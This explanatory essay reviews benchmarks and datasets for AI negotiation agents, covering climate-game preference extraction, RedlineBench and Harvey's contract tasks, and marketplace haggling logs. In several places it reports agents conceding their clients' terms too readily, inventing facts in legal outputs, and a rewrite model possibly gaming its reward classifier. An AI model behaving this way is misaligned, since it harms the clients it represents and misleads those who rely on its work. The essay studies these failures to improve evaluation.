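To see how much the output varies, Benac and colleagues converted the same set of papers five times and compared all ten pairs of results. They matched each goal with the closest one in the other conversion, and did the same for each country's actions. They scored the matches by cosine similarity, which represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. The mean similarity was 0.791 for goals and 0.960 for actions.

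It makes sense that the actions were more stable, because each action comes from one country's paper and is compared only within that country. The goals come from all the papers at once, so the model has to either list flood defences, drought relief and early-warning systems, for example, as three goals or combine them into one called "adaptation".

The 0.791 is an average text similarity, not the share of goals that stayed the same from one conversion to the next. Slightly rewording every goal could produce the same average as completely changing a few. Text similarity can also miss a reversal in meaning. "Rich countries must pay for flood defences" and "rich countries must not pay for flood defences" share nearly all their words, but a party that strongly supports one presumably opposes the other.

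More importantly, both figures measure the similarity of labels, which don't appear in the payoff formula. The formula uses the stance scores, the links between actions and goals, and the all-or-nothing marks. Benac and colleagues give no similarity figure for the stance scores or the links, so two conversions could have identical goals but differ on who gains from a deal. Since the actions are so stable, a better test would be to calculate every party's payoff from the same set of commitments in all five conversions.

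The five conversions also used the same pipeline, which evidence suggests understates the uncertainty. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. A model could repeat its labels from run to run and still give a different estimate of how common such tweets were when the researchers set up the task in another reasonable way. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels can shift even between prompts that mean the same thing, especially when the task calls for interpretation. Judging whether a country "moderately" or "strongly" supports a goal also calls for interpretation.

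### Whether the extracted preferences are correct

Scores can agree perfectly between runs and still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can always read three kilograms too high. Language models can make this kind of consistent error, and a study of policy submissions, which are similar to position papers, suggests how large the problem could be.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, used 348 submissions to the European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI that had both a free-text statement and survey answers from the same organisation or person. The survey measured respondents' concern about safety, their concern about rights, and the importance they placed on AI systems being explainable, each on a scale from 0 to 5. A language model scored the same three things from the text alone. Its scores agreed almost perfectly over five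 runs (above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement), but their correlation with the survey answers was 0.176 for rights, 0.097 for explainability and 0.029, essentially zero, for safety.

The model may have read the texts correctly. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that their prompt captured how prominent a concern was in the text, while the survey measured how strong it was. Organisations also write for an audience. Business associations expressed more concern about AI risks in their public submissions than in the survey, while public authorities and several other groups showed a smaller difference or the opposite one. Survey answers are also imperfect, since they depend on how the questions are worded.

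The climate pipeline's task is somewhat easier, because readers can often tell from a country's paper whether it supports or opposes a goal. The strength of its view is harder to judge. A participant who devotes two pages to forests and one line to finance may be following the template for the exercise, or may think the finance demand is too obvious to need explaining. If the model treats length as a sign of how strongly a country holds a view, it will probably do so in all five conversions.

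The participants who wrote the position papers are the best people to check the model's scores. Researchers could ask each of them to score their own country on the 45 goals without seeing the model's scores, then count how often the two sets of scores differ by one level, by more than one, or in direction. In a role-play, the participant's answer is close to final because no actual government behind the paper could want something else.

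Two or three experienced negotiators could check the rest by reading the papers independently and deciding which actions help achieve which goals. It would be important to compare their answers with each other first. If they can't agree on whether joining a pledge materially advances a goal, the papers don't settle the question, and a model that gives the same answer every time only makes it look settled.

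Outsiders can't easily run either check because Benac and colleagues release the processed games but not the original position papers. They withhold the papers to respect the terms on which they obtained them.

Earlier work by one member of the team did include a comparison with practitioners. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 fill in planning templates that frontline negotiators use, based on two real, anonymised cases. One template lists the facts and norms the sides agree or disagree on. Another works back from each side's stated position to its motives and values. Over 30 runs, GPT-4's versions of the same template had an average similarity of about 0.98. For one case, the average similarity between GPT-4's templates and those filled in by practitioners was 0.93 and 0.92.

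The second comparison is more useful because it could have exposed an error that the model made 30 times in a row. But it is still a loose test, since two summaries of the same case will share many names and topics even if one mixes up which side wants what. The 0.93 score would be easier to interpret next to the score of a deliberately wrong template. Some of the 13 negotiators whom Ma and colleagues interviewed also worried that language models have a Western bias, which repetition wouldn't reveal.

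### A test with known answers

A different classroom exercise shows how researchers could test the extraction against known preferences. Cass (2006), in *Student Incentive Structures in Classroom Simulations*, describes a climate negotiation for university students based on the 2000 talks in The Hague. Each student represents a country and receives a private table of points for every disputed provision in a draft treaty. The student then writes a position paper of five to seven pages and negotiates for about five hours. Two-thirds of the grade depends on the paper and one-third on the points won.

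One provision concerns whether developing countries accept limits on their emissions. The tables for the United States and China assign these points:

| Treaty text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries "shall" accept limits | +275 | −300 |
| They "may voluntarily" accept limits | +130 | −100 |
| The provision is deleted | −300 | +250 |

Researchers could give only the students' papers to a pipeline like that of Benac and colleagues and compare its stance scores with the tables. For each difference, they would have to check whether the model misread the paper or the student left something out. Students base their papers partly on their own research, so some differences wouldn't be model errors.

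The tables also show how much detail a five-level scale loses. China loses 300 points if the treaty requires developing countries to accept limits, and up to 675 if China takes on a commitment of its own. A model could reasonably score both as "strongly opposed", and the game would then treat them as equally bad. A negotiator who knew the difference might accept the first to avoid the second.

Known payoffs don't guarantee a good game, however. In the early years, students found loopholes in the tables that let almost everyone get an A, and Cass had to close them. If tables that people wrote deliberately had loopholes, a matrix of 990 scores produced by a language model could easily have some that nobody has noticed, such as a goal that every party supports and one party can achieve alone.

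### What the conversion drops

Exact wording is the first thing lost when position papers are turned into a game. The pipeline deliberately merges similar phrasings to avoid filling the game with duplicates, and it could easily merge "shall" with "may voluntarily", a difference worth 200 points to China in Cass's exercise. Diplomats spend much of their time on such differences. The draft treaty that Cass's students receive is full of alternative phrases in square brackets, and their task is to remove every bracket.

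The game also leaves out legal detail, because a commitment is either 0 or 1 and can't contain an amount, a deadline, a definition or a procedure for checking compliance. A designer could create separate commitments for $1 billion and $10 billion, but the list would soon become unmanageable. Conditions are especially hard to represent. A country may promise to pay into a fund if four others do, but deals in the game are final and involve only two parties. The country would have to commit to paying in a deal with one of them before it knew whether the other three would follow.

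Persuasion has no role either. The players exchange offers but no arguments, and the matrix G stays fixed throughout, so nothing a party says could change what another party wants. Cass reports that by the end of the classroom talks, the students were discussing little except points, and that a remark from the student representing Tuvalu often restored a sense of purpose. In the climate games, Tuvalu could influence the other parties only through its own commitments.

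The game also rules out broken promises, which occur even in classroom diplomacy. In one of Cass's sessions, the students playing oil-producing countries made a series of contradictory agreements and abandoned all of them at the last minute, which helped to cause a deadlock. The American negotiator Frank Loy recalled that at the actual talks in The Hague, he and a group of European delegates "physically shook hands" on a deal, which the wider European side then rejected. These games don't test a negotiator's ability to judge whether the other delegation can deliver what it promises.

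The last major loss is private information. Every player in the climate games sees the whole matrix, including exactly how much each of the others cares about each goal, so no player has to work out what the other side wants. In TERMS-Bench, that was the part of bargaining that Claude Opus 4.7 handled worst. Benac and colleagues note that the games could be played with preferences hidden. This would make them harder, but the hidden numbers would still come from papers that the parties wrote for others to read, and a party's stated position may differ from what it would accept.

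## Contract drafts marked up by lawyers

Lawyers negotiating a contract bargain mostly over its exact wording, which the climate games leave out. One side sends a draft as a Word file, and the other returns a redline with every deletion and insertion tracked. The two sides may disagree over whether a supplier must repair a fault "promptly" or "within four hours". A test preserves such differences in wording if the agent has to edit the draft.

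In June 2026, Crosby, an American law firm that relies heavily on AI, and micro1, which supplies AI developers with expert-made data, released a test of this kind called RedlineBench. Experienced lawyers who negotiate contracts for a living produced its drafts by role-playing deals between fictional companies.

### Three deals, four turns each

All three deals are between AgentCo, a young company with an AI product for human-resources departments, and a much larger customer. The two sides negotiate a master services agreement, which sets the general terms for a software subscription.

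In the first deal, a customer called LargeCo sends its own standard contract and AgentCo makes the first changes. In the second, AgentCo sends its contract and LargeCo makes the first changes. The third deal is about ten times as large, and AgentCo's lawyers have been told the company must win it. The customer, GiantCo, sends a services agreement that wasn't written for software. AgentCo has to adapt it without making so many changes that GiantCo loses patience.

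Each negotiation lasts four turns, with the sides alternating. The agent receives the Word file as it stood after the previous turn, a brief on the deal and its own side's playbook (private instructions on preferred terms, fallbacks and limits), but not the other side's. It edits the file and returns it for grading. The next turn starts from a lawyer's draft instead of the agent's, so giving away an important term on turn 2 doesn't weaken the agent's position on turn 4.

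### From redlines to rubrics

A lawyer's redline shows what changed but seldom why it mattered, so the lawyers also wrote rubrics, which are lists of pass-or-fail criteria based on the changes they considered most important. For example, a criterion might require the draft to cap AgentCo's liability at a year's fees. Together, the criteria test whether the edits are legally sound, follow the client's business instructions, ask for about as much as the client's position allows, reflect what the other side is likely to accept, and help to close the deal.

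Several lawyers independently made the opening changes to each contract, and other lawyers then responded to their drafts. Each deal therefore branches into several paths with separate rubrics, which makes an agent's score depend less on one lawyer's preferences. For example, if one lawyer opens by contesting the liability cap and another by contesting the price, the second turn has two versions.

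For grading, a program converts the agent's file into text that shows the edits. Three language models judge each criterion, and the majority decides. The overall score gives equal weight to each of the 12 combinations of deal and turn, so turn 1 counts for a quarter of the score even though it has 14.7 percent of the criteria.

### A weak first turn

| Model | Overall | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
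|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 50.7% | 55.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 58.8% |

The overall scores are close together, and the first turn accounts for some of the differences. Averaging only the later turns gives scores of 52.9 to 57.4 percent and puts Claude Opus 4.8 slightly ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. micro1 averaged three runs for each model except Claude Fable 5, which it could run only once because access was restricted.

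All four models also scored lower as AgentCo than as the customer, by 4.3 to 8.4 points. The order of turns explains most of this gap, though micro1 attributes it to the harder commercial judgment that the weaker party needs. AgentCo makes the first changes in two of the three deals, so opening turns make up a third of its turns and a sixth of the customer's. If each model's score depended only on the turn, AgentCo would still trail by 4.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose actual gap is 4.3, and by 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.8, whose actual gap is 8.4.

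micro1 has published results for only these four models, and their developers have all released newer ones since. A related test in *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes the more recent Claude Opus 5.5. It uses clauses from official Japanese model contracts, and the agent has to list the risks to its client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5 percent of the points in a checklist based on the official commentary. It also served as the judge, so it was grading its own work. The much smaller model that the paper introduces covered 24 percent and did worst on clauses tilted against the client.

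### The bias toward acceptance

Once the other side has marked up the draft, "accept" criteria require the agent to keep a change and "reject" criteria require it to push back. The models passed 80 to 99 percent of the "accept" criteria, depending on the model and turn, but only 6 to 50 percent of the "reject" criteria. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gaps. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest, passing 98 percent of the "accept" criteria and 6.6 percent of the "reject" criteria on the second turn of the third deal.

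micro1 explains the larger gaps in that deal by its must-win instruction. But the instruction went to AgentCo, and the second turn belongs to GiantCo, which has far more bargaining power. The gap also appears in the other two deals, where neither side had such an instruction.

Accepting too many of the other side's changes inflates an agent's deal-closing score. Suppose the other side makes ten changes, and a careful lawyer would accept eight and reject two. An agent that accepts all ten gets 80 percent of the decisions right but concedes both terms it should have defended. The four models scored 82.5 to 86.2 percent on the deal-closing criteria, compared with 41 to 57 percent on the other four qualities. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest deal-closing score. micro1 warns against reading the deal-closing scores as skill at closing deals.

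One fix would be to calculate the two pass rates separately and average them. An agent that accepted everything would then score 50 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 would score 52.3 percent on its worst turn.

Other research has also found that models concede too easily. Yang and Nyarko cite work by Qian and colleagues (2026) in which models conceded on trades where a human would have held out. Agents in the catering study by Sajja and Zimmermann signed some contracts that were worse than no deal, while those in TERMS-Bench almost never did. The limit in TERMS-Bench was a single number, which is easy to compare with an offer. An agent in RedlineBench has to work out from a playbook and a business brief whether a reworded indemnity is acceptable.

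### How lawyers and models edit

micro1 also compared the edited Word files directly, without any judges. It classed an edit as a block edit if it touched at least 30 percent of a paragraph.

| Editor | Redlines per task | Average length of an edit | Block edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 29.5 | 101 characters | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.0 | 510 characters | 81.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.6 | 318 characters | 62.3% |
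| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1 | 518 characters | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.8 | 464 characters | 68.2% |

Lawyers usually made about three small changes in each paragraph they edited, while the models made one large change. A small change, such as replacing "promptly" with "within four hours", shows the other side exactly what is in dispute. If an agent replaces the whole paragraph, the other side's lawyer has to reread all of it and may suspect that something else has changed. The rubrics don't seem to penalize such block edits much, since GPT-5.5 had both the highest score and the largest share of them.

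The bias toward acceptance may also arise partly because agents overlook some of the other side's changes. An overlooked change stays in the draft and presumably passes an "accept" criterion just as a deliberately accepted one would. This would fit the table, where GPT-5.5 made the most redlines of the four models and had the smallest gap between "accept" and "reject" criteria, while Claude Opus 4.8 made the fewest and had the largest gap. Asking the agent to list every change by the other side, with a decision and a reason for each, would help distinguish oversight from deliberate acceptance.

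### Taste, agreement and open-ended work

A rubric based on one lawyer's redline may reward that lawyer's habits, such as always contesting governing law, which some lawyers never do. If the models were losing marks mainly on such preferences, they should score higher on the issues that many lawyers raise.

The branching paths let micro1 check this. It grouped criteria that called for similar changes to the same part of the contract. Each group's consensus score depended on how many lawyers had raised the point, how much weight they gave it and how consistently they pushed the same way. For example, several lawyers independently targeted the fees clause when opening the second deal and the limit on liability when opening the third. As consensus rose, the models' scores drifted down to between 30 and 40 percent.

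This is evidence against the objection about taste, but it overlaps with the finding about first turns, because consensus was highest on turn 1, where the models did worst anyway. The lawyers could agree more easily on that turn because they were all marking up the same clean contract, whereas on later turns they were answering different drafts. Comparing high- and low-consensus criteria within turn 1 would separate the two effects, but micro1 pooled the turns.

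The first turn may also be harder because it is more open-ended. Suppose a contract has 60 clauses and the rubric covers ten of them. An agent that edited ten clauses at random would hit fewer than two of the right ones on average. On later turns, the other side's changes show which clauses are in dispute, and the "accept" criteria are easy to pass. If a third of the criteria are "accept" criteria and a model passes 95 percent of them, it needs to pass only 35 percent of the rest to score 55 percent overall. A model's score could therefore rise from 30 to 55 percent between turns with little improvement in judgment.

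Researchers could also tell the agent which clauses the lawyers changed on turn 1 and see how far its score rises. A large rise would mean that the agent can draft the changes but can't tell which clauses to change.

A weak opening matters whatever its cause, because real lawyers face the same open-ended task. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models bargained over several issues in an invented game, and their opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the parties' priorities did. If contract talks work the same way, an agent that leaves a bad liability clause alone on its first turn may never get it changed.

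RedlineBench also lacks a score for lawyers. Its makers could have graded each lawyer's redline against rubrics that other lawyers wrote for the same draft. GPT-5.5's overall score of 50.5 percent would be close to the professional standard if lawyers averaged 55 percent, but far below it if they averaged 85 percent. micro1 concludes that current models remain well short of lawyers, but the overall score alone can't establish that. The low pass rate on "reject" criteria is better evidence, because competent lawyers would be very unlikely to let nearly all of those changes through.

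### Harvey's contracting tasks

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms and companies, has a larger set of contract tests. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 500 tasks, each set at a single point in a negotiation. The agent gets a folder containing the contract, earlier drafts, a playbook, emails and internal memos, along with a short instruction to produce the next document, such as a redline or a list of open issues.

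The assignments are based on real legal work, but the folders aren't records of real deals. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), the same team explains that the parent benchmark started from client matters that practising lawyers had handled. The team broke these into typical assignments and developed a pipeline to generate documents and scenarios. The sample acquisition is fictional.

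In one contracting task, the parties have already exchanged drafts of a services agreement. In its latest redline, the other side adds demands for larger credits when the service fails, a right to terminate after a single bad month, a 50 percent fee for early termination, and a move to Delaware law. The earlier drafts and emails show what each party has conceded. The agent should accept the points on which the parties have converged, such as the general caps on indemnities, and keep bargaining over the service credits, which are within its authority. It should reject the single-month termination right and refer the choice of law to a person. It then has to produce a new redline for the other side and an internal list of what is settled, open or awaiting a decision.

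Unlike invented games, this task usefully tests whether an agent refers an issue to someone with more authority. A company that lets an agent negotiate needs to know that it will stop at the limit of its authority. In this example, an agent that accepted every demand would fail.

The public task *Negotiate Vendor Agreement Contested Terms* has 12 files, including a third redline, a playbook with hard limits, a counterproposal, market data and three spreadsheets. The parties are deadlocked on five terms. For each one, the agent must write compromise language that could go straight into the contract, a series of fallback positions, and a rationale that addresses both sides' concerns.

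That task has 57 criteria, and the agent gets credit only if it meets all of them. Harvey argues that a report identifying eight of ten risks in an acquisition isn't 80 percent useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal. This argument fits a list of risks better than a negotiation, where two good lawyers may send different drafts. All-or-nothing grading is fair only if any competent lawyer would insist on every criterion.

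Requiring every criterion to be met also magnifies small errors. An agent that met each of 57 criteria 99 percent of the time, with its failures scattered at random, would complete the task only 56 percent of the time. If judges wrongly failed 1 percent of criteria at random, a perfect answer would also pass only 56 percent of the time.

Grupen and colleagues acknowledge that each task is a separate step and that no counterpart responds. The instruction also specifies the agent's next step, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether to keep negotiating or walk away. RedlineBench has a similar limit, since lawyers wrote all the drafts that the agent answers. In one experiment, Cosentino and colleagues required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. The agents' individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.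 An agent may therefore score well on separate turns without reaching a good deal.

*Adversarial Negotiation Dynamics in Generative Language Models* (2025) has models mark up a contract for both the buyer and the seller, but the contract is itself written by a model and is a very short one for the sale of 100 machines. Each model is told only to improve the contract for its side. The task includes no playbook or business context, so it provides no reason to give up one term to get another.

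### Data rooms modelled on acquisitions

Before a buyer signs an acquisition agreement, its lawyers search the target company's records for problems. This search is called due diligence, and the online folder that holds the records is called a data room. The findings affect the price, the promises the seller has to make and the conditions for closing.

*Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes synthetic data rooms that Harvey built to test agents. One, for a fictional company called Sentinel Cloud Security, has more than 3,500 documents. They total about 45 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than a model can take in at once. The agent has to find the problems and write a memo recommending what to do about each.

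Some of the planted problems are in a single contract, such as a major customer's right to leave if the company changes hands. Others are gaps, such as an office with neither a lease nor proof of ownership. The hardest require the agent to combine clues from several files. Harvey has an answer key because it planted the problems, whereas nobody can be sure what the lawyers missed in a real data room.

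The Sentinel deal is modelled on Google's $32 billion acquisition of the security company Wiz, but only in its industry, size and type. The deal contains no evidence of how Google and Wiz negotiated. The test also stops before any bargaining begins, so it measures preparation for negotiation. Pereyra's announcement gives no results.

### Commercial interests and outside checks

The makers of both benchmarks have commercial interests in the results. According to CodeX TechIndex's *Crosby*, Crosby uses software agents and lawyers to review, redline and negotiate commercial contracts. The finding that models still need lawyers suits Crosby, and the finding that they need better training suits micro1. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* reports that Crosby will fund two research fellows with OpenAI, whose model ranked first. Harvey plans to train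 models using its data rooms and its customers' feedback.

RedlineBench doesn't rank Crosby's own service. But LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, compared its product with other companies' models in 3,282 contract reviews and ranked its own product first on all 21 types of provision.

Outside organisations have tested newer models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, though these don't appear to include the contracting tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, meeting 96.3 percent of the criteria but completing only 27.1 percent of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 percent.

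Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a rule that a task scores zero if the output contains any material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. The highest scorer, Astra for Law 6.2, got 20.8 percent. Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria (96 percent) but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9 percent. Checking for required points doesn't detect an invented email or a wrong date elsewhere in the document.

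These runs also exposed faults in the tests. Vals AI found that converting Word files for the judges lost the tracked changes, so the judges couldn't see which text an agent had inserted or deleted. It fixed the problem and sent the correction to Harvey. Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Under all-or-nothing grading, these could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible. Harvey still supplies the tasks and rubrics, so the outside runs can't show whether the rubrics' criteria are the right ones.

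RedlineBench has no comparison with human lawyers, but an earlier study by the same testing company compared legal AI tools with independent lawyers, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Harvey's assistant beat the lawyers by 24.7 points at answering questions about documents but trailed them by 14.7 points at redlining, according to New Market Pitch's *Is Harvey better than a lawyer today?* The study dates from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but its design is worth repeating.

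### Drafts from actual negotiations

Finished contracts are plentiful. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (2025) contains 1,038,766 contracts that public companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Like other signed contracts, they show only the final terms. Some contract benchmarks don't need earlier drafts. *ContractScrub*, for example, tests the final check for errors and inconsistencies.

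Drafts with the edits still visible are much rarer. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu et al., 2025) uses 20 contracts negotiated by the New York utility Con Edison, ten for services and ten for equipment, with tracked edits from the negotiations. The researchers also wanted every intermediate draft and the reason for each change, but had neither.

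The team inferred which revisions were acceptable from whether anyone had edited them. They counted a clause that differed from the standard template as acceptable if nobody had edited it and unacceptable if somebody had. This produced 287 acceptable and 143 unacceptable revisions. The method is reasonable but crude, because a company may leave a bad clause alone in exchange for a better price, or because nobody noticed it.

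A Llama language model classified 65.7 percent of these revisions correctly, slightly below the 66.7 percent it would have scored by labeling every one acceptable. A classifier trained on synthetic revisions reached 84.7 percent. The team then trained a model to rewrite unacceptable clauses, and the classifier rated 81.9 percent of the rewrites acceptable. That figure is weaker evidence because the same classifier supplied the reward during training, so the model may have learned to produce whatever the classifier scores highly. No supplier or Con Edison lawyer had to agree to the new wording.

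Three-quarters of the unacceptable revisions in the records concerned a handful of provisions, including indemnification, insurance and the time allowed for performance. Counts like these could help check whether the issues RedlineBench's lawyers prioritized are also the ones that delay actual deals.

The classifier has trouble with changes to amounts and dates, which can matter more than any other wording in a contract. It also doesn't account for who the supplier is, although one supplier may refuse a term that another would accept. More data would probably help, but few companies are likely to publish their drafts. Con Edison's drafts were so sensitive that the team ran every model on its own machines, which limited the size of the models it could use.

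## Haggling records from online marketplaces

Records of haggling are much easier to find than contract drafts, because online marketplaces keep them automatically. When a buyer offers $60 for a lamp listed at $100, the site logs the offer, the reply and whether a sale followed. Researchers have records of tens of millions of these negotiations, far more than of any other kind.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced CraigslistBargain, one of the earliest marketplace benchmarks. Its items come from actual advertisements on Craigslist, an American classified-ads site, but it contains no real haggling records. Recruited participants role-played its 6,682 dialogues as buyers and sellers, each with a target price that the researchers had assigned. The advertisements give the owners' asking prices for goods such as bicycles and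 sofas, but not the sale prices.

### Recognising what a buyer wants

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has built a benchmark from real conversations. The benchmark, described in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), tests whether an agent that answers buyers on a seller's behalf understands what the buyers want. It has 9,892 products and 3,014 tasks. The paper also reports 622 product categories, which matches none of the four category levels in its table (85, 700, 1,336 and 1,611).

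The list of possible intents comes from about 10,000 real dialogues on a second-hand marketplace, from which a language model extracted everything the buyers seemed to want. Further steps removed near-duplicates, relabelled entries according to expert rules and merged those with similar meanings. This left 17 broad intents, divided into 39 actions and then into 65 narrow labels, such as asking whether a product is authentic.

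The test dialogues are synthetic, but the listings and the catalogue of intents are based on real documents. A program picks a real listing and a plausible sequence of intents, and a language model writes a buyer's message for each intent. The agent under test sees the listing, the conversation so far and 20 candidate labels, and has to pick the labels that fit.

Scoring compares the agent's labels with the ones the messages were meant to express. If a dialogue has three correct labels and the agent names four, two of them correctly, its precision is 2/4, or 50 percent, and its recall is 2/3, or 67 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which falls closer to the lower value, and here it is 57 percent.

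Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the best F1 score in the study, 55.0 percent, on three-turn dialogues. GPT-5-chat had the highest precision, 56.7 percent, and never gave a label outside the 20 options. More than half of DeepSeek-V3's answers were outside those options. Most models did slightly better with three turns than with two, but their scores declined when the dialogues got longer.

Wang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that models can write a convincing buyer more easily than they can understand one, but the labels may be at fault. Accuracy was 83 to 87 percent on well-defined requests, such as questions about authenticity, but only 18 percent on greetings, and it is hard to believe that these models can't recognise a greeting. Some labels also seem to describe the seller's job instead of the buyer's wishes, including "promote logistics service" (4 percent) and "ignore inappropriate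 request" (16 percent). If people given the same 20 options also scored around 55 percent, the labels would be the problem.

The benchmark doesn't score prices or deals. An agent could identify every intent and still sell a $500 phone for $300.

### FishBargain and its sellers

In *FishBargain*, another Alibaba team (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent it built that does set prices, for people selling their belongings on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace. These sellers often miss messages or haggle badly. The team collected 11,130 dialogues between real buyers and sellers and used them to summarise common sales tactics, such as comparing the product with others on the market.

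On each turn, one part of the agent works out what the buyer is offering, which can take some arithmetic ("how about 20 percent off?"). A second part decides whether to accept, counter, refuse or answer a question, taking into account how the buyer might respond. To counter, the agent draws a price at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price. A language model then writes the message, using a tactic also chosen at random. Some tactics involve promising extras, such as free shipping, a gift or after-sales service, that the seller may not want to provide.

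In the team's evaluation, a language model alone reached a deal in 55.3 percent of dialogues, and the full system did so in 69.3 percent. Adding only the part that reads the buyer's offers raised the language model's rate to 68.2 percent, so most of the improvement came from reading the offers correctly.

The price results are harder to interpret. The paper measures

(deal price − seller's lowest price) ÷ (list price − seller's lowest price)

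and states that a higher value is better for the buyer. The formula implies the opposite, because it rises with the deal price. The full system averaged 0.154, against 0.048 for the plain model. If the formula is right, a seller who listed a phone at 2,000 yuan and would accept 1,500 could expect about 1,577. That beats the plain model's 1,524 but is still close to the seller's limit.

Kong, Han and colleagues report that thousands of sellers have tried FishBargain, but their paper doesn't compare completed sales with and without it. GPT-4o judged whether each test dialogue had ended in a deal, although a buyer who agrees to a deal may never pay. In *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, Kuno (2026) found that buyers on Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where people haggled in public comments below each listing, often agreed on a price and then failed to buy. Those who promised to pay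 immediately backed out less often, and sellers were more willing to accept their offers. An evaluation that only checks for agreement would miss whether buyers follow through, and could favor an agent that collects promises from unreliable buyers.

### What eBay's offers show

The largest public record comes from eBay's Best Offer feature. It covers 98 million listings from May 2012 to June 2013, according to NBER's *best offer sequential bargaining* page. Backus and colleagues examined the more than 25 million listings that led to bargaining.

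Much of the behavior fits economic theory. People with better outside options and buyers who chose slower shipping got better terms, and the shipping result suggests that patience helps in bargaining. But Backus and colleagues also found habits that existing theories don't explain. A large concession by one side tends to bring a large concession from the other, and both sides like to split the difference between the last two offers.

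Splitting the difference is so popular that a higher offer can be less likely to succeed. Backus and Tadelis (2020) report in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* that sellers are less likely to accept 55 percent of their latest asking price than 50 percent, so a buyer would do better to offer $50 than $55 on a $100 item. An agent that assumed a higher offer always helps would get this wrong, as would any simulated seller whose chance of accepting rises steadily with the price, like the counterpart in TERMS-Bench.

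Sellers who list at a multiple of $100 get first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers who list at nearby prices, but they are 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis think buyers take a round price as a sign that the seller is keen to make a deal. A benchmark that scored only the prices of completed sales would count the round number as a mistake.

The logs also show how often real haggling fails. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2024) find that 37 percent of negotiations for the median eBay product end without a deal. Most agents in the invented games rarely failed to reach a deal when one was possible. The comparison isn't exact, because in some of the failed eBay negotiations no price would have suited both sides. To find out how many, economists have to estimate what prices the buyers and sellers would have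 accepted.

### Working out a limit from offers

Economists can infer these limits from people's moves, as Larsen did for the used-car sellers. Suppose a seller lists a used camera at $200. A buyer offers $120, the seller asks for $170, the buyer offers $150, and the seller accepts. Each move bounds the buyer's or the seller's limit, provided an assumption about behavior holds.

| Move | Bound | Assumption |
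|---|---|---|
| Buyer offers $120 | Buyer's limit is at least $120 | Buyers don't offer more than they would pay |
| Seller asks for $170 | Seller's limit is at most $170 | Sellers don't ask for less than they would accept |
| Buyer offers $150 | Buyer's limit is at least $150 | Buyers don't offer more than they would pay |
| Seller accepts $150 | Seller's limit is at most $150 | Sellers don't accept a price that leaves them worse off |

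The buyer's limit is therefore $150 or more, and the seller's is $150 or less. The sequence doesn't show how much more the buyer would have paid or how much less the seller would have accepted. A refusal followed by a counteroffer is weak evidence of the seller's limit, because a seller who would have taken $90 for the camera might still refuse $120 and ask for $170 in the hope of getting more.

A final refusal is more informative. If the seller had turned down $150 and the talks had ended there, his limit would presumably be at least $150. This assumes that he didn't reject a worthwhile offer out of irritation or let it lapse by missing the 48-hour deadline. If he expected a better offer from somebody else the following week, $150 would still be a lower bound on what he would accept that day, but not on what the camera is worth to him.

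Freyberger and Larsen calculate bounds under several sets of assumptions. The weakest is only that people accept and reject offers rationally. A stronger one is that buyers who value an item more never make lower offers than buyers who value it less, which allows researchers to learn about one buyer from another. Suppose a second buyer, in the same position, opened at $130 and later walked away for good from a price of $165. Her limit is then at most $165. The first buyer opened lower, at $120, so his limit can't be higher than hers. Since he also offered $150, his limit is between $150 and $165.

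The stronger assumption gives a much tighter range, but it fails if the first buyer likes to start low. The basic assumptions can also fail, for example on Mercari. A buyer who can back out for free might offer $150 for a camera, keep looking and buy a cheaper one elsewhere, so the offer wouldn't prove that he was willing to pay $150. eBay sellers have had the same problem, according to Kuno, and eBay later introduced automatic payment when a seller accepts an offer.

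Researchers can still use wide bounds to study a whole market. In the used-car auctions, for example, Larsen estimates that failed negotiations waste 12 to 23 percent of the possible gains from trade.

### From logs to simulated bargaining

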